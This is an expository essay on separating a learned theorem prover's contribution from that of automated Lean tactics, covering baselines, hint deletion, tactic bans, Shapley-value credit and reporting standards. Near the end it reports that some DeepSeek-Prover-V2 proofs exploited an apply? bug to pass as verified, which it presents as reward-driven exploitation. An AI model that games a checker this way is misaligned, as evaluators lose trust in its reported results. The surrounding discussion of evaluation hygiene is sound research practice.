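Suppose a finished prose proof contains the remark that a² + ab ≤ 2b², since 0 ≤ a ≤ b. A reader accepts this at a glance, because neither a² nor ab can be larger than b². In Lean, `nlinarith` can prove it without a hint by finding the identity

2b² − a² − ab = 3a(b − a) + 2(b − a)².

Both terms on the right are products of known comparisons, so neither can be negative. OpenAI's proof of the 1964 problem used the same kind of certificate, but that certificate was the whole proof, and without `nlinarith` the model might have had no proof. In this case, without the tactic, the writer would need a few more lines to bound a² and ab separately, and the larger argument would stay the same.

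So once the argument is known, losing a tactic mainly makes the formal proof longer and slower to write. But a research proof may contain many thousands of such remarks, and a model that had to justify each one from basic rules might never finish. Automation can therefore deserve much credit for a formal proof even if it contributed almost nothing to the theorem.

The work resembles the last stage of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, except that the automation there sometimes proved the theorem even when the draft was wrong. This could hardly happen with local smoothing, because no tactic could prove that result if the argument failed.

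A tactic's failure is also more informative when a prose proof already exists. During a proof search, a failed call usually means only that the prover should try something else. But if `ring` fails to confirm an equality stated in the prose, either the step needs an assumption that the writer left out or the prose is wrong. The `ring` tactic is good at catching sign errors, the kind of mistake that led OpenAI to withdraw three of its October manuscripts. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code.

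Tactics help little with the other parts of formalisation, such as choosing definitions, supplying background assumed in the prose, and making sure that the formal theorem is the intended one. Language models now do much of this work for arguments that people found. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes using AI to verify his own papers and gives instructions for other mathematicians who want to do the same. Formalisation can also involve mathematical choices. Buzzard noted that Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a somewhat different route through the literature from the one his team was following.

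## How to measure the model's share and the tactics' share

To separate a learned model's contribution from that of its tactics, researchers can run the tactics without the model, change what the model passes to the tactics, remove some of the tactics, or keep the tactics and change only the training. These experiments measure different things, and each can give misleading results.

### The automation-only baseline

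The simplest test is to run automation on the same problems without a learned model, since any problem it solves did not need one. In Bakšys and colleagues' Dafny version of miniF2F, Dafny alone verified 38.9% of the test problems with empty proofs. The best language model they tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 62.7% within four attempts, so about three-fifths of the successes needed no model.

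A baseline sets a lower limit on what automation can do, because it covers only the tools a researcher ran. Lean's `grind` missed 28 problems that Dafny verified, and Dafny missed 12 that `grind` solved. A researcher who ran only one of them would have credited the model with problems that the other tool could solve.

Time limits on individual tactic calls also affect the count. The tidy search of 2021 solved 44 test problems with limits of 8, 16, 64 and 128 rounds but only 43 with a limit of 32. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to calls that timed out. One problem hardly matters, but a search on a slow computer could miss more.

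A baseline can come out too high on library theorems because a tactic may use the theorem being tested to prove it, as `grind` did with theorems about lists. The same can happen with `aesop` and `simp_all`, a variant of `simp`, so Qian and colleagues rejected the most straightforward way of testing tactics on Mathlib. This is less likely with contest problems, which are seldom in the library.

Even a perfect baseline would not show how the model solved the problems that automation can also solve. If `grind` closes a goal in one call and a model proves it in forty elementary steps, the model still found those steps, even though the problem didn't require a model.

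### Deleting and replacing hints

A finer test is to keep the tactic and change the facts the model gives it. If a proof still passes without those facts, they contributed nothing. Polu and colleagues did this for a few of OpenAI's printed proofs in 2022, and it would take little effort to do for every proof a prover finds.

Deleting hints one at a time can make a necessary fact look useless. The hints in OpenAI's proof of the 1964 triangle inequality include one fact twice, so the proof would still work without either copy, although it needs one of them. The test therefore also has to delete hints in groups.

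Replacing the model's hints shows whether it chose them well. The replacements can be picked at random or taken in order from a list of candidates, and the two methods may leave opposite impressions. For the 1964 problem, only one of the 286 ways to pick three squares from the earlier list of 13 gives the squares of the three differences. If no other choice works, random hints will almost always fail, which makes the model's choice look impressive, but a loop over the same list succeeds within 377 calls, which makes the choice look easy.

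Both results would be correct. The random test compares the model with chance, while the loop tests whether the problem needed a model. The critics of 2022 doubted that it did, so the loop is the better test of their claim. The researcher should finalize the list before looking at the model's proofs, since seeing which hints worked makes it much easier to write a good list.

Extra hints can also do harm. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) reports that `grind` solved 76 of 1,484 problems without hints and 83 when given the library facts that a known proof had used. The added facts let it solve 27 new problems but made it fail on 20 that it had solved without them. `grind` applies each fact wherever it matches, which can generate enough new statements to use up its budget.

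A fair baseline would run `grind` both ways and count a problem as solved if either run succeeds, which gives 103 problems, still only 7%. The paper attributes most of the failures to a missing idea, such as an intermediate step or a construction, which no fact from the library would have supplied. A hint test should therefore also cover witnesses and intermediate lemmas. If a script proves the key fact on one line and calls `nlinarith` without arguments on the next, a test that only deletes hints will miss that fact's contribution.

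### Withholding tactics

Tactic ablation approaches the question from the other side. The researcher bans certain tactics and counts the problems that the prover can no longer solve. To do this in an orderly way, one needs a classification of tactics. Zhengqin Fan and Simon DeDeo provide one in *Ablation and the Meno*, with five levels:

| Level | Kind of tactic | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single logical steps and control of the script | `exact`, `apply`, `intro`, `cases` |
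| 1 | Organising the proof, with no automated reasoning | `have`, `suffices`, `rw` |
| 2 | Rewriting expressions into a standard form | `simp`, `ring`, `norm_num` |
| 3 | Solvers and library search | `linarith`, `omega`, `grind` |
| 4 | Knowledge of one area of mathematics | `continuity`, `measurability` |

A tactic may call others from lower levels but never from higher ones, so it makes more sense to ban tactics from the highest level down. If only `ring` were banned, a prover could still do some of the same algebra by writing `linarith`, which uses `ring` to check its certificates. For olympiad problems, the interesting bans would be on levels 2 and 3, since few contest questions are about measurability.

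The levels record which tactics can call which, so they are only a rough guide to how much mathematics a tactic does. `norm_num` is on level 2 and `measurability` on level 4, but `norm_num` does far more in a typical olympiad proof.

Fan and DeDeo's experiment withheld non-constructive reasoning, which can prove that an object exists without showing how to find it. They removed Lean's axiom of choice, which such arguments rely on, and the tactics that may use it. They have not used the levels to measure success on olympiad problems.

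Fan and DeDeo tried this on three theorems from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*: Russell's paradox, the completeness of the real numbers, and the fact that a set always has more subsets than elements. Their system, Meno, which runs on Claude models, proved all three many times with and without the ban. They then used another language model to measure how similar the proofs were. The ban made less difference than one might expect, partly because many of the unrestricted proofs were already constructive.

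This ban also doesn't follow the levels. It covers `field_simp` and `by_contra`, which only sets up a proof by contradiction, but allows `omega`, `simp` and `ring`. An experiment on the dispute about olympiad proofs would have to choose which tactics to ban by how much searching or calculating they do.

### Why a ban at test time is unfair

Suppose a prover trained with `nlinarith` solves 50 problems out of 100, but only 20 when the tactic is banned during the test. A second prover of the same kind, trained from the start without `nlinarith`, solves 35. The 30-problem drop in the first prover's score overstates the tactic's contribution, because the same kind of model can solve 15 of those problems if it learns other methods during training.

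Training makes this likely, because a model that can finish an inequality with `nlinarith` gets no extra reward for learning the names of the library facts needed to prove it by hand. If the model writes whole proofs, a single banned call makes the entire proof fail. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* raises a related worry, that a model might rely so heavily on `ring`, `linarith` and `simp` that it never learns the underlying arguments.

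Retraining the prover without the banned tactics removes the unfairness but adds a complication. A prover that learns from its own proofs will find fewer of them without strong tactics, especially early on, so it has less to learn from. The gap between the two provers then reflects the lost training data as well as the lost tactics. Whether to count that data as part of the tactics' contribution is a matter of definition, so it helps to report results for the ban both with and without retraining.

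*Nazrin* comes closest to an experiment with retraining. It converted existing library proofs into sequences of small "atomic" steps, which worked for about 58% of 170,180 theorems. It sorted the theorems so that each came after the ones it depends on, trained a network on the converted proofs from one slice, and tested it on the next. With 15 seconds per theorem, the prover solved 34% of a sample from Mathlib. It proved some theorems that `aesop` and `grind` could not.

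So a small network can learn to prove library theorems without calling `linarith` or `simp`. But the developers did not train an otherwise identical network with the full set of tactics, which is needed to measure how much the restriction reduced performance. They also did not test the prover on olympiad problems. Even this prover had a little automation, because a program tried a few closing steps before running the network.

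One can also give a model tactics it has never seen. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a program that extracts reusable tactics from existing proofs. GPT-4o, working within a proof-search tool, proved 11 of 50 theorems with the built-in tactics, 18 with extra tactics from an older method, and 30 with extra tactics from the new one. It learned about the extra tactics only from its prompt, so it had not been trained to use them. However, the researchers chose theorems suited to measuring tactic reuse, so the gain on an ordinary benchmark would probably be smaller.

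### Changing only the training

Another test is to compare two versions of a model that use the same tactics and search budget, as OpenAI did with its 2022 prover before and after expert iteration. "HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving" reports a similar comparison with a smaller change. One version learned to prefer proofs that Lean could check quickly, and the other learned to prefer proofs with few steps. After three days, the first had solved 50.4% of miniF2F's validation problems and the second 47.5%.

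The version trained for speed made 40% fewer calls that timed out, but `linarith`, `ring` and `norm_num` appeared about equally often in both versions' proofs. The model seems to have become better at choosing when to make a slow call, while still using the tactics. That improvement came from learning, but it depends entirely on the tactics.

This kind of comparison also measures only the gain from the last part of training. The weaker version has already trained on a lot of mathematics, so the three percentage points are only part of the model's share. Measuring the whole share would require comparing the trained model with a program that picks at random from the same moves, as Duan and colleagues did in geometry with random points.

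### One model in two proof assistants

Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of model for two proof assistants, one with tactics and one without. This avoids unfairly banning tactics from a model trained to use them, since each version learns to work with what it has. But the library, the training data and the usual length of a proof also differ between the two assistants, so the difference in scores measures the combined effect of these differences and the tactics.

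Many researchers avoid comparing results across proof assistants. *LeanDojo* (2023), which introduced a prover called ReProver, states that miniF2F results from different proof assistants are not comparable and compares ReProver only with other provers in Lean. Jiang and colleagues decline to compare their Isabelle results directly with Lean provers because the tactics differ so much. They are right if the aim is to rank models. Researchers studying tactics are interested in the differences in results between proof assistants, but they still have to show that the tactics caused them.

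### Dividing shared credit

Researchers can divide the credit by a fixed rule once they have scores for the model alone, automation alone and the two together. They can't use the losses from removing each part as shares, because in the earlier example those losses added up to 65 problems for a prover that solved 40.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings, solves this problem. Each part's share is the average number of problems it adds, taken over every order in which the parts can be added. In the example, automation solves 5 problems if it comes first and adds 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 17.5. The model solves 10 if it comes first and adds 35 if it comes second, so its share is 22.5. The two shares add up to the 40 problems that automation and the model solve together.

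Here is the same calculation for the two experiments that come closest to supplying all three scores. The figures are percentages of miniF2F's test problems.

| | Metamath and Lean, 2021 | *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.3 | 30.3 |
| Automation alone | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| Both | 24.6 | 39.3 |
| Automation's gain if added first | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| Automation's gain if added second | 23.3 | 9.0 |
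| Automation's share | 20.65 (84%) | 14.95 (38%) |
| Model's share | 3.95 (16%) | 24.35 (62%) |

In the 2021 experiment, the separate scores add up to 19.3, but the two parts together reached 24.6 because some problems needed both a tactic and a model to call it well. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, the separate scores add up to 51.2, more than the full system's 39.3, because the parts solved some of the same problems. If the full system solved everything that either part could solve alone, then at least 29 of the 96 problems it solved were solvable by each part alone.

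The Shapley value splits this difference equally. In 2021 the surplus was 5.3 points, so each part gets its own score plus half the surplus. In 2022 the overlap was 11.9 points, so each part gets its own score minus half the overlap. The equal split is a convention and doesn't come from the data.

The shares are fairly stable in some respects. Automation's share on the validation half is 83% in the first experiment and 33% in the second. Its share of the 2021 result falls from 84% to 78% with eight attempts per problem instead of one.

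The shares depend much more on what "model alone" means. The model-alone score of 1.3% comes from Metamath, while the other two scores come from Lean. If the same model could have solved 10% of the problems in Lean with only the weakest tactics, automation's share would fall from 84% to 66%.

The 30.3% has the opposite fault, because Codex could still call `auto` and `simp`. If Codex had managed only 1.3% without them, automation's share would rise from 38% to 75%. Much of the difference between the model's 16% share and its 62% share a year later may come from what the researchers removed, so the table doesn't show that the model's share grew by that much.

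The rule can also give the same shares to opposite cases on a single problem. If neither the model nor the tactics can solve the problem alone but together they can, each gets half the credit. Each also gets half if both could have solved it alone. A share of 50% can therefore mean that both parts were essential or that neither was, so the three original scores should always accompany the shares.

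### What to ask of a reported result

A new prover's score is hard to interpret without a baseline run on the same version of Lean with a comparable budget. Cao and colleagues give the example of proving that 116 is the inverse of 24 modulo 121 (24 × 116 = 23 × 121 + 1). A short proof ending with `rfl`, which tells Lean to compute both sides, works in version 4.9.0-rc1 but fails in 4.17.0-rc1. If a model ran on the older version and its baseline on the newer one, the difference in versions would make it appear that the model had solved a problem automation could not.

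Unequal budgets cause similar errors. Kripner and Straka warn that their own comparison with other provers mixes Lean versions, ways of counting attempts and search budgets. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* offers a better method, at least for tactics. It tests every tool on the same version of Lean, allows ten seconds per theorem for everything from collecting facts to the final check, and counts only theorems that all the tools could attempt. A learned prover needs more than ten seconds, but its developers could give the baseline the same computing time.

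The benchmark problems may no longer separate strong provers. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that four recent models all solved the same 203 of miniF2F's 244 test problems and all failed on the same 22, which leaves only 19 to tell them apart. A lead of two or three problems is therefore very weak evidence that one model reasons better than another.

A report should also list the tactics that the prover could use, because readers may otherwise mistake a large calculation for an argument. For example, the tactic `native_decide` settles a statement by compiling it into a program and running it. Lean's kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the proof depends on the whole compiler being correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements, and they advise evaluators to ban the tactic or restrict it carefully.

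At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench, were not proofs at all. They relied on a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal. The bug allowed `apply?` to report success when the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. A prover trained by trial and error tends to repeat whatever earns the reward, so it can learn to exploit such a bug.

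The Lean community has since released `comparator`, a stricter checker that accepts only a short list of axioms. *Numina Fuse* (2026), a study of AI agents that prove lemmas in Lean, counted a proof only if `comparator` accepted it with only three standard axioms allowed. This rule excludes `native_decide` but allows `nlinarith` and `grind`, because the kernel checks their proofs in full, so measuring the tactics' share still requires a list of the tactics used.

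Next, the formal statement has to match the original problem. Otherwise some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the statement, and that share won't be counted in a comparison between model and tactics. Ospanov and colleagues tested this by having one language model translate each problem from ordinary language into Lean and another, Goedel-V2, try to prove the translated statement. The pair solved 77.5% of the original test problems counting every verified proof, but 49.2% excluding proofs of greatly simplified statements.

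Automatic checks do not reliably catch errors in translating problems into formal statements. For one translator, a language model acting as judge approved 97.5% of the translations, while human experts approved 62.7%. Such errors also affect research problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Harmonic's prover Aristotle settled a problem of Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the discrepancy until the prover found an easy proof. Had nobody compared that version with the original question, the result would have looked like a breakthrough in reasoning.

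*Discover and Prove* (2026) applies a stricter rule, called Hard Mode. A formal statement may not contain any quantity that a human contestant would have to work out, so the prover must find the answer as well as check it.

Faulty statements can also hide a model's ability. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had both scored zero. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two, so weak reasoning did not explain their earlier failures on those problems.

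Finally, the developers should publish the proofs. Outsiders need them to test the effect of deleting hints, or to find out whether one call to `grind` proves the hard part of a 300-line script. They also need the exact versions of everything involved. The *Numina Fuse* study recorded its versions of Lean and Mathlib but acknowledges that it did not record the version of the program that ran the agents, so even a careful repetition might give different results.

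A log of failed attempts would also be useful. A hint the model proposed on its first attempt looks the same in the finished script as one it reached after 4,000 failures, but the early hint is much better evidence that the model had learned which hints to try.
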